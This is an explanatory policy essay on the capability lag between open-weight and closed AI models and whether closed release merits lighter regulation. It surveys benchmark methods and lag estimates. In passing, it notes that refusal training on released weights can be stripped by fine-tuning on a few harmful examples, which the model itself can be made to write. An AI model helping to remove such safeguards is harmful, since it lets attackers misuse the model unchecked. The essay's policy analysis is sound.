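# How far open-weight AI models trail closed ones, and what that means for lighter regulation of closed release

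## Closed release, open weights and regulatory designations

A company can release an AI model by running it on its own computers and answering customers' requests, or by publishing the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, so that anyone can download and run it. A company that keeps the weights private can see what customers do with the model and cut them off, which gives regulators some reason to ask less of it. That reason weakens if anyone can download an equally good model a few months later.

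The American company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 without publishing the weights. A regulator worried about hacking might give the model lighter duties because Anthropic can monitor and ban users. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.AI released GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both models and found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that they were about equal on 70 short cybersecurity tasks, though GLM-5.2 only kept up with an older Anthropic model on long simulated attacks. For the short tasks, at least, someone Anthropic had banned in May could carry on in June with a model that nobody can ban them from using. The regulator would then have to decide what, if anything, to change about the lighter duties.

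### Weights, APIs and the controls that go with them

Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how a model turns an input into an output. They hold what the model has learned, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains, so whoever has them can reuse, modify or adapt the model. With an API (application programming interface), the customer's software sends a request over the internet to the developer's servers, which run the model and send back only the answer.

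The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, describes the range of access that developers give to their models. At one end are models that outsiders cannot use at all, such as Google's Flamingo. Next are models that outsiders can use through an API (Claude 4), followed by models that customers can also fine-tune, that is, train further on their own examples, without holding the weights (GPT-5). Further along, developers publish the weights, and at the far end they publish the training code and data as well. Most models that people call "open source" are less open than that. Meta's Llama models, for instance, come with restrictive licences and without training code, so "open-weight" describes them better.

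For regulation, the most important point on the spectrum is where the weights become public. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places the critical boundary there because a developer cannot undo the release. In a closed, or API-only, release, the developer keeps the weights private and offers the model only through an interface it controls. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model.

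A developer with a closed model can scan traffic for signs of abuse and put classifiers (programs that flag or block dangerous requests) between the user and the model. It can check who its customers are, limit their usage, and close the accounts of those who misuse the model. When someone finds a way round a safeguard, the developer can patch the hosted model for every user at once. With published weights, a fix reaches only the people who choose to install it, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, and the developer can no longer see misuse or trace it to a source.

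A closed developer can also switch the model off. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). That was a blunt use of the control, but no order could have disabled the open-weight model GLM-5.2 worldwide.

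Nobody can undo the publication of weights. Users can copy the files to private machines, where the developer can neither monitor nor delete them, and share them with others. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but this training is easy to remove. Tse and colleagues cite work in which a small number of harmful training examples removed it, and they add that an attacker can get the model itself to write those examples. Once one competent team removes the safeguards and posts the altered model, anyone can download it. The very largest models are a partial exception, because running and retraining them takes a lot of computing power. For open models at the frontier (the best capability that any released model has reached), Tse and colleagues think this risk comes mainly from well-resourced actors.

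Closed release gives a developer ways to control a model but does not guarantee control. Thieves can steal the weights and insiders can leak them, and *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) adds that some closed models run on the customer's own premises, where the developer may be unable to revoke access. Fine-tuning through an API can also override a hosted model's guardrails. *Beyond Release* (2025) notes that an easy-to-use interface attracts more users, including more malicious ones, whether the model is open or closed.

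### Designations and the duties they bring

A designation is a classification, made by a regulator or set out in law, that imposes duties. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, the main criterion for "systemic risk", if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). In the United States, a June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are "covered frontier models", based on their cyber capabilities.

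The duties look much the same across jurisdictions. In *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared US state bills with international approaches and found four recurring measures for frontier developers. Under the EU classification, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess its risks, report incidents, and take precautions that include cybersecurity. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they do. Anthropic's own proposal (2026) adds reports of critical incidents within 15 days and an independent evaluator with access to the developer's most capable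 models. The US order is less demanding. It invites developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and it rules out interpreting that section as a licensing requirement.

### Marginal risk

How much a regulator should require depends in part on how much danger the model adds. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) framed this as marginal risk, the extent to which open models raise the risk of intentional misuse beyond what closed models and older technologies, such as web search, already allow. By extension, the marginal risk of any release is the risk it adds beyond what people can already do with available technology.

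A little notation makes the link to closed release clearer. Write $R(A)$ for the total risk when $A$ is the set of tools that people can get. The marginal risk of releasing a model $m$ is then

$$R(A + m) - R(A).$$

A credit for closed release rests on a different comparison, between two ways of releasing the same model:

$$B(A) = R(A + m_{\text{open}}) - R(A + m_{\text{closed}}).$$

$B$ is the risk that the developer avoids by keeping the weights private. It is large when the open version would give attackers something new and the controls on the closed version stop them. But $B$ depends on $A$, which grows. If someone publishes another open-weight model, $o$, that does the dangerous job as well as $m$, attackers can use $o$ to do whatever the controls stop them from doing with $m$, so $B(A + o)$ should be close to zero. The marginal risk of $m$ also shrinks, whichever way its developer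 releases it, so the arrival of $o$ can look like a reason for fewer duties as easily as for more.

The measure can miss a large cumulative increase, because each release joins the baseline for the next one and each small increase can look acceptable by itself. Tse and colleagues raise this problem for open-weight releases and recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend.

### A lighter designation for closed models

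A reduced designation is a lighter classification given to a model because its developer releases it only in closed form. It could exempt the developer from certain duties, such as outside evaluation, or raise the capability level at which duties begin.

The framework by Tse and colleagues comes close to the second version. It was written jointly by Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organisation, and Z.AI, the maker of GLM-5.2. They hold that proprietary models "can tolerate higher risk thresholds", because safeguards and restricted access reduce some of the risk, and that an open-weight model should count as crossing the same misuse threshold at a lower level of capability. This is guidance for developers and has no legal force. The framework adds caution for open models, whereas a reduced designation would ease the requirements on closed ones, but the practical result is similar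 because a closed model passes at some levels of capability where an open one does not.

Other sources approach the idea indirectly, through safeguards. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) interprets the EU rule as covering only models that actually exhibit systemic risk, so a very capable model with near-perfect guardrails might escape the classification. Near-perfect guardrails seem implausible on weights that anyone can retrain, so this reading would tend to favour closed models. Anthropic's proposal sets its scope by computing power and money, regardless of release mode, but one of its options for blocking unsafe models depends on the risk that a model poses "as deployed", after allowing for active safeguards. A law can also favour closed release without mentioning it. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) observes that a duty to monitor or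 control use falls hardest on open-weight developers, who can do neither.

No known law in force grants a reduced designation for closed release. The EU's AI Act defines general-purpose models "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market" (quoted in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, 2026), and its exemption benefits open-source models. The text of the US order does not distinguish between open and closed models. In practice, open models may receive the lighter treatment, since Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported that American open-weight models are exempt from the voluntary federal review. The government has not published the framework for that review, and according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, outsiders do not know which models it covers. The FRONTIER Act would apply to both kinds of release, but a developer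 that later publishes the weights of a closed model would make a "substantial modification" and would need to assess catastrophic risk again.

Some participants in this debate want developers to have the same duties however they release their models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that open-weight models are potentially riskier because developers can hardly guard or monitor them and can never withdraw them. He still wants the same mandatory testing for every sufficiently capable model, and would use the results to judge whether the open ones are more dangerous. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) treats publishing weights as a business decision that should not affect a developer's duty to reduce risk. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), a draft statute, takes a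 middle position on lawsuits over harm. Courts would consider how the developer distributed the model and who had material control of it, but neither fact would create a presumption for or against liability.

Dries Buytaert, the founder of the web software Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that responsibility for harm should fall on whoever controlled the choices that led to it. This principle raises a further objection, because a closed developer controls more of those choices than an open-weight developer does and so might bear more responsibility, yet a reduced designation treats that control as a reason to require less of it. The principle and the lighter designation are compatible if the designation drops other duties but keeps the duty to operate the controls.

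### The argument for a time limit

If a regulator did grant such a credit, there is a simple argument that it should run out:

1. Closed release lowers risk, because it keeps the developer's controls in place.
2. The controls matter only while the people they stop have no adequate substitute.
3. Substitutes arrive within months.
4. So any credit for closed release should be limited in time.

Whether closed release lowers risk depends on how developers use the control it gives them. Logs don't help stop misuse if nobody reads them, and banning a user does little if they can open a new account right away.

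An adequate substitute, or comparable open model, is an open-weight model good enough to replace a given closed model for the use that worries the regulator. Whether a model qualifies depends on that use. GLM-5.2 could replace Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks but did not match it on long attacks. The results did not cover biology, so a regulator concerned with pathogens could not have drawn any conclusion from them.

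The capability lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it. AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months for cyber capabilities in mid-2026. The window is the time between the release of a particular closed model and the arrival of a comparable open-weight model. AISI regards the window as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before the same capabilities become available without safeguards.

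The conclusion also requires a premise missing from the list, that a credit should last no longer than the reason for it. Regulators often keep a rule after its reason has gone, because stable rules have value and checking costs money. The premise would hardly matter if the window lasted years, but for Opus 4.6, a credit based on short cybersecurity tasks would have lost its reason after about four months.

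## How the lag between open and closed models is measured

The four-month figure for Opus 4.6 came from one pair of models and one set of tasks. A more general figure needs a scale for scoring every model and a rule for turning scores into time.

For the rule, take an open-weight model whose weights came out on date $D$ and which scores $S$ on some test. Its capability lag is

$$L = D - T(S),$$

where $T(S)$ is the first date on which any released closed model scored at least $S$. In *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), yaroslavvb applied this formula to the Intelligence Index, a composite of difficult tests that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs. Z.AI's GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, so GLM-5.2 had a lag of 3.4 months.

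### Months behind and points behind

The score gap is the difference in points between the best closed model and the best open model on a given date. When yaroslavvb collected the data, the gap was nine points, with the closed Claude Fable 5 at 60 and the open GLM-5.2 at 51.

The gap is roughly the lag multiplied by how fast closed models improve, so the gap can grow while the lag shrinks, or the reverse. If open models trail by six months and closed models gain one point a month, the gap is six points. If closed models speed up to two points a month and the lag falls to four months, the gap grows to eight points. If closed models instead slow to half a point a month and the lag grows to eight months, the gap shrinks to four points.

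A time limit on a credit for closed release has to be based on the lag, because both are lengths of time. The lag is also safer to calculate than the gap in benchmark scores, because benchmark points have no natural unit. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that a small step in a benchmark score can be a large gain in capability, or the reverse. Stretching one part of the scale changes the score gap but not the lag, as long as the models stay in the same order.

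### Lag at release and current lag

The formula counts up to the day the open model's weights were released. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports both this lag at release and the current lag, which counts up to the present day. On 4 November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on another Artificial Analysis scale, the Progress Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, so the lag at release was 64 days. On 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, and the current lag was 93 days because another 29 days had passed.

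The current lag grows by one day every day until someone publishes a better open model, when it drops to that model's lag at release. Amazon released its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December with a lag at release of 175 days, but the current lag kept growing because Kimi K3.1 Pro already scored higher. If a new open leader arrives every $P$ days, always with a lag at release of $L$, the average current lag is $L + P/2$. With $L$ at 64 days and $P$ at 60, the average is 94 days. An analyst who averages over releases will therefore report a shorter lag than one who averages over days, even if both use the same scores.

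For regulation, the lag at release shows how long a closed model stayed ahead of open ones. On this index, an open model matched Fable 5.1 after 64 days. The current lag shows how old the best downloadable capability is, but it does not predict when open models will match today's best closed model. On 3 December that was Claude Fable 5.2, with 368 points, and no open model had yet reached its score.

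### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

Most benchmarks are useful for only one to three years before the best models score close to 100%. To compare models over longer periods, the research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) set out the approach, which resembles a technique from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams.

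The index gives each model $m$ a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $d_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the model's expected score on the benchmark, as a fraction of full marks, is then

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - d_b)}}.$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the expected score rises with capability. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08, respectively. A model at 140 should score 25% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML. A model at 150 should score 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML.

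A statistical program estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together from the models' scores. It can compare two models tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models' scores link those benchmarks. Epoch AI then fixes the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The current version covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, and leaves out any model with fewer than four scores.

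The index measures general capability. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model can score low despite being very capable in its own field, so an open model could be good enough for one dangerous use well before its score suggests it.

### A worked example: Kimi K2.6

Moonshot released the weights of an earlier model, Kimi K2.6, on 20 April 2026. Epoch AI gave it a score of 151.60 in a table published in May. The lag is the time between the release of the first closed model to score at least that much and the release of Kimi K2.6.

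| Model | Released | Score | Interval | Days before Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 | 146.38–157.62 | 256 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.21 | 146.92–157.69 | 195 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.45 | 150.79–161.36 | 153 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 155.89 | 153.05–164.24 | 74 |
| Kimi K2.6 (open) | 20 April 2026 | 151.60 | 148.44–159.28 | 0 |
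| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 158.22 | 155.43–165.84 | 3 days after |

GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro fall just short of the required level. Google's Gemini 3 Pro is the first closed model to reach it, which makes the lag 153 days, or about five months.

That answer is sensitive to small errors in the score. If Kimi K2.6 scored 1.6 points lower, which is about six percentage points on the ARC-AGI curve, it would only match GPT-5 and its lag would rise to 256 days. If it scored two points higher, it would pass Gemini 3 Pro, and the first closed model at its level would be GPT-5.2, for a lag of 130 days. The lower score changes the lag more because the closed frontier barely rose between August and November 2025, so a small difference in score over that period corresponds to a large difference in time.

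The published intervals are much wider than 1.6 points. The interval for Kimi K2.6 overlaps the intervals for GPT-5, which is eight months older, and GPT-5.5, which came out three days later. Going by overlap alone, Kimi K2.6 could be eight months behind or not behind at all.

Overlapping uncertainty ranges make the difference between two models look less certain than it is, because the errors in their estimates are partly shared. A change in the data that raises one model's estimate often raises its neighbours' too. To account for this, Epoch AI draws random samples from its benchmark scores, refits the index to each sample and compares the two models within the same refit. It counts the open model as having caught up if that model beats the closed one in at least 5% of the refits.

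This rule favours open models. If Kimi K2.6 beat GPT-5.3 Codex in only one refit out of twenty, they would count as level, and the lag would be 74 days at most. Epoch AI reports that its estimate of the average lag for early 2026 would rise from four months to six if the open model had to have the higher best estimate. A regulator can reasonably use the 5% rule to judge when an open model might plausibly be a substitute for a closed one, or compare the best estimates to judge when it probably is.

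### Counting threshold crossings

Ihle (2026) measured the lag without an index, using scores from 17 separate benchmarks, nine with public questions and eight with private ones. Each benchmark was divided by thresholds, usually at every five percentage points. The lag at each threshold is the time between a closed model first crossing it and an open model first doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on its release on 12 September 2024, and the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 crossed the same ones on 20 January 2025, about 4.3 months later. R1 has the same lag, 130 days, on Raschka's index.

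Ihle collected about 110 such crossings. The main difficulty is that few benchmarks test every important model. The measured lag is too long when a benchmark omits the open model that would have crossed first, and too short when it omits the closed model that would have. Ihle had Claude Opus 4.7 judge which crossings to reject for this reason, and overruled it only to restore some that it had rejected. The first model to cross a threshold has also often scored a little above its true level by luck. Benchmarks usually test more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances of a lucky early crossing and so lengthens the measured lag.

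Some lags have not ended yet, because a closed model has crossed the threshold and no open model has. Leaving these out can make the average lag look much too short. Suppose closed models cross five thresholds on the same day, and open models follow after 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 months. The true average is six months, but an analyst who looks after seven months and counts only the three finished lags gets an average of four. The bias is worse for more recent closed models. If closed models crossed a set of thresholds three months ago, every finished lag in that set is three months or less. A chart that omits unfinished lags and dates the rest by the closed model's release will therefore show open models catching up faster and faster, even if the true lag has not changed.

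Ihle avoids the false trend by dating each lag by the open model's release. A gap that closes in April counts towards April, however long ago it began, which makes recent months comparable with earlier ones. But the average still leaves out gaps that have not closed. If open models have stopped making progress on some kind of task, the method will not show it until one of them crosses the next threshold. An analyst could recover part of this information by treating each unclosed gap as a lag of at least its current length, as medical researchers do with patients who are still alive when a study ends.

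### Other choices that change the answer

The measured lag can depend on whether test questions are public, because developers can train their models towards public questions. Epoch AI sees some evidence that open-weight developers do this more aggressively than closed ones, which would make the lag look too short. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, its open-weight V4 Pro was about level with closed models that were two months old. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested V4 Pro on its own suite, which included non-public tests, and found it closer to GPT-5, which was then eight months old. V4 Pro scored 90% on GPQA-Diamond, a public science test, against 91% for Claude Opus 4.6, but 44% against 60% on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI had kept private.

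Secret questions probably do not explain the whole difference. V4 Pro also scored 32% to Opus 4.6's 46% on a hacking test that CAISI built from challenges on an existing training platform. The suite may therefore have covered more of the skills V4 Pro was weak in.

Private tests can also make the lag look too long. Testers who want to protect their questions often run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies, and Ihle warns that faulty set-ups at these companies can slightly degrade the models. CAISI ran V4 Pro itself and checked its set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores. Closed developers may also have had an advantage on some supposedly private tests, and Ihle cites OpenAI's access to FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, as an example. An inflated closed score moves $T(S)$ earlier and lengthens the measured lag.

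An open-weight developer may offer a model through its own servers before it publishes the weights. Using the earlier date makes the measured lag shorter. Raschka uses the date the weights are published, which is the better choice for regulation because the developer keeps its controls on the model until then.

The lag also depends on which date is used for the closed model. Epoch AI's table has two dates for OpenAI's o3: 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced it, and 16 April 2025, when OpenAI released it. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B-Thinking came close to o3's score on 25 July 2025, and no closed model before o3 had scored as high. Its lag is 100 days from o3's release and 217 from the announcement. The release date fits the score better because Epoch AI scored the April version.

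Closed laboratories may reach a given score months before they release a model that can match it. Including those unreleased models would lengthen the measured lag, and both Raschka and Epoch AI mention the omission. It matters for someone asking how far ahead the closed laboratories are, but less for a credit tied to closed release, because the window starts only when customers get access.

Many models have effort settings that control how much computation they use for reasoning before they answer. In the October 2025 version of its index, Epoch AI gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a score of 137.97 without extended reasoning and 142.39 with it. Testing closed models at low effort therefore shortens the measured lag, while testing open models at low effort lengthens it. Epoch AI now takes each model's best result on each benchmark across all settings. This is fairer, but it still slightly favors models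 tested in many settings, which in Epoch AI's tables are often closed.

The measured lag depends on the choice of index and its version. yaroslavvb matched DeepSeek V3, an open model from December 2024, with Claude 3 Opus and put its lag at 9.8 months. The research firm SemiAnalysis used a different composite index and judged V3 level with GPT-4o, which had come out about seven and a half months earlier. Forecasts also depend on the index. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Doubleword, 2026) extended the trend on one index until the lag reached zero on that date, then repeated the exercise on 18 benchmarks because a single one might mislead. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on the predicted date.

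Indexes also change over time. Version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, whose contents appear in Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*, kept none of the nine tests in version 4.1.1 unchanged. Scoring old models on a new version avoids mixing scales, but tests hard enough for today's models barely distinguish those of 2023. On the version yaroslavvb used, Solar Mini, a small open model, ranked above stronger open models of its time, and yaroslavvb removed it by hand.

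Revising the index can lengthen or shorten the measured lag, and the change can be large. Moonshot released the original Kimi K2 in July 2025. The October 2025 version of the Epoch index scored it at 134.84, a level that OpenAI's o1-mini had reached 303 days before Kimi K2's release. By May 2026 Epoch AI had added results, refitted the index and merged the effort settings, and Kimi K2's score was 140.60. The first closed model at that level was now o1, so the measured lag fell by more than three months, to 207 days, although Kimi K2 had not been retrained.

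## Estimates of the overall lag from 2024 to 2026

Published estimates of how far open models trail closed ones in general ability range from a few weeks to more than a year. The estimates vary partly because open models got closer after 2023. But analysts' estimates for the same model also differ by several months, because they chose different tests or counted different things.

### The wait for a match to GPT-4

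In November 2024, TIME reported on an Epoch AI study that put the best open models about a year behind the best closed ones. The study compared the benchmark scores and training compute of hundreds of notable models released since 2018. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model released in July 2024, matched the first version of GPT-4 about 16 months after OpenAI released it. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* gives a similar result for the WeirdML benchmark, where open models took more than a year to reach GPT-4's level.

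Other analysts estimate a much shorter lag for the same model, Llama 3.1 405B. Raschka puts it at 71 days on release, which matches the time since the release of OpenAI's GPT-4o. In October 2025, Epoch AI rated the Llama model level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model until September 2024. By that measure, there was no gap for about seven weeks.

The figures of 16 months and 71 days can both be right. Open models stayed below GPT-4 for 16 months, until Llama 3.1 405B passed it. That same release came close to a much newer closed model, so the lag at its release was only 71 days. A regulator who had given GPT-4 a lighter designation in March 2023 would have needed the 16-month figure.

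Even the window for GPT-4 depends on how closely an open model has to match it. In a later analysis, Epoch AI counted an earlier open model, DeepSeek-V2, as having caught up after about 14 months. DeepSeek-V2 scored 125 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and GPT-4 scored 126, a difference that is not statistically significant.

Closed models were also easier to catch in this period because they improved slowly. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o mainly to make GPT-4 cheaper and faster, so the best closed models were not much more capable than GPT-4 until late 2024. On the firm's composite of four tests from those years, Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 39.9 in mid-2023, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model than GPT-4, scored 75.7. By December 2024, the open-weight DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 and GPT-4o scored 95.5.

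### DeepSeek-R1

By then OpenAI had moved ahead again. In September 2024 it released o1-preview, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. The full o1 followed in December. Epoch AI found that o1 scored 20 percentage points higher than Phi-4, the best downloadable model of the time, on GPQA-Diamond, the public science test, and 29 points higher on MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems.

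DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview came out. Ege Erdil, in a newsletter listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, wrote that R1 rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. American technology shares fell, and people in Washington began to believe that China had caught up with the United States.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3* (2026), argues that much of the reaction to DeepSeek's R1 had little to do with the model's ability. People compared the roughly $6 million spent on computing for DeepSeek's base model with the entire budgets of American laboratories. DeepSeek also offered a free app that showed the model's reasoning, which few users had seen before. It released R1 just before several American companies released new models, so the gap looked smaller than it would have a few weeks later. Mowshowitz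 estimates that DeepSeek was about eight months behind overall at that point, although it had matched some important features sooner.

Tests support the view that R1 had come close to o1 without equalling it. SemiAnalysis found a gap of 12.1 points on a composite of reasoning tests, and R1 also fell short on WeirdML. SemiAnalysis dates the match to DeepSeek's updated version of 28 May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview. CAISI tested both versions and found that the score on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 58% to 73%, and the score on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, rose from 25% to 45%.

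So the window for o1-preview lasted either four months or eight and a half, depending on whether a near match counts.

Llama 4, the next big American open release, did not narrow the lag. TIME had reported in 2024 that it might if Meta published its weights, which Meta did in April 2025. Llama 4 Maverick scored 133.5 on the October 2025 version of Epoch AI's index. That was lower than o1-preview, which was almost seven months old when Llama 4 came out, and lower than an update of DeepSeek V3 released two weeks before Llama 4.

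### Epoch AI's three months and four months

In October 2025 Epoch AI reported that open models lagged closed ones by an average of three months (3.5 before rounding, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3). It plotted the best closed and best open scores over time, then averaged the time between the two lines across capability levels, from January 2023 onwards. The average score gap was seven points, with an interval of 0 to 14.

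The steep fall from the "about a year" of November 2024 exaggerates how much open models gained between the two studies. Most of the months behind the new average came before Epoch AI published the old one. Epoch AI had also changed its method, and now used its composite index and counted near-ties as matches.

Epoch AI repeated the exercise in May 2026. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model available and found the most recent closed leader that this model had plausibly matched. The lag averaged four months, and the score gap was eight points, with an interval from 7 to 11. Epoch AI described this as slightly more than its earlier result. The two lag estimates alone are weak evidence that the lag had grown, because the difference between them is well within the earlier uncertainty and the switch to averaging over days would tend to lengthen the later estimate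 anyway.

The four-month estimate may also be too short for early 2026. Epoch AI compared the eight-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, an improvement that took OpenAI eight and a half months. The two figures are consistent only because Epoch AI counts near-misses as matches when it measures the gap in time but not when it measures it in points. The stricter rule described in the previous section gives a lag of six months.

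### CAISI's tests of three Chinese models

CAISI runs its own tests, and its results have been less favourable to open models. It tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and judged it the most capable Chinese model yet released. K2 Thinking outscored GPT-5 on one mathematics test, by 93% to 92%. It did much worse on agentic tasks, in which a model uses software tools over many steps. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, it scored 40%, against 74% for GPT-5 and 47% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. On SWE-Bench Verified it scored 56%, against 63% for GPT-5 and 67% for Opus 4.

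CAISI did not convert these results into a lag in months. But Moonshot released K2 Thinking five and a half months after Opus 4 came out, and K2 Thinking still trailed Opus 4 on all three agentic tests. The lag on that kind of work must therefore have been longer than five and a half months, though there was hardly any lag on school mathematics.

CAISI estimated an overall lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026. It scored each model's capability from its success on tasks in five equally weighted fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On its scale, 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored 800, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released a day earlier, scored 1260. With that gap, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 Pro had a 50% chance of solving.

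yaroslavvb measured a lag of only 2.2 months for the same model, the smallest in that series. The Artificial Analysis index placed V4 Pro level with Claude Sonnet 4.6, from February 2026, rather than with GPT-5. CAISI had committed itself to its set of tests before it saw the results, so it cannot have picked the ones on which V4 Pro did badly. Its choice to give hacking and abstract reasoning as much weight as mathematics still matters, because V4 Pro was weak in the first two and nearly perfect in the third.

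The count of threshold crossings on 17 benchmarks, explained in the previous section, helps to reconcile the two figures. In 2026, open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. The private-test lag is close to CAISI's estimate. CAISI compares American models with Chinese ones, whereas the count compares closed models with open ones, but restricting the count to Chinese open models gives almost the same results from July 2024 onwards.

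CAISI's next full assessment found a shorter lag. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. SemiAnalysis also matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, using different tests. yaroslavvb estimated the lag at 3.4 months. Z.AI itself placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would mean a lag of two months at most.

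The detailed scores show why these claims differ so much. On four of CAISI's nine tests, three in mathematics and one in science, all five models in the comparison, including GLM-5.2, scored at least 90%. GLM-5.2 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.8 on the science test. But on PortBench, the private programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, no better than V4 Pro, while Opus 4.8 scored 61% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. An analyst who relies on tests that every leading model nearly passes will find almost no lag, however much the models differ on harder work.

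Epoch AI found another long lag in September 2026, using a test of visual and spatial reasoning based on photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture. The best AI score had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open models were about seven months behind. Few developers are likely to have trained their models for this task, so the result is useful evidence about ability outside the usual benchmarks, though the test covers only three pieces of furniture.

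### The dispute over Kimi K3

The sharpest disagreement was over Kimi K3. Moonshot released it on 16 July 2026 only through its own app and API, and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* said K3 had caught up with models that defined the American frontier "just weeks ago". Its evidence came from Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. K3 ranked above Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building web pages and other interfaces, and above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in the broader text ranking.

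Moonshot made the more modest claim that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in overall performance. The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, whom Mowshowitz quotes, objected that people were drawing conclusions from nearly saturated benchmarks and user rankings without trying K3 on very hard problems. Arena measures which of two answers people prefer, which is relevant to a company choosing a chatbot, but votes on everyday requests are weak evidence of the most difficult tasks a model can complete.

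Mowshowitz himself estimated a lag of at least four months, with six as his median guess. He expected K3 to do somewhat worse in practice than on benchmarks, partly because Moonshot had run every test at the highest effort setting. He also cited a preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch AI's index that placed K3 between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. According to Epoch AI's May table, the first closed models at that level came out on 5 or 19 February 2026, depending on K3's exact score. The lag to 27 July was therefore between five and six months (158 to 172 days). The score was also exactly what the trend in earlier Chinese models predicted, so it gave no sign of a sudden leap.

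The researcher Ryan Greenblatt used a different method to reach an estimate of about eight months. He looked at how well K3 did mathematics in a single pass, without writing out any reasoning. This is a way to judge pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, separately from the later stages that teach a model to reason and use tools. He placed K3 about halfway between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, which were then roughly fourteen and eight months old, and allowed for K3's other advantages. His method is harder to game than a public benchmark, but the finished model matters more to a regulator than one stage of its training, and Mowshowitz thought K3's later training was closer to the frontier.

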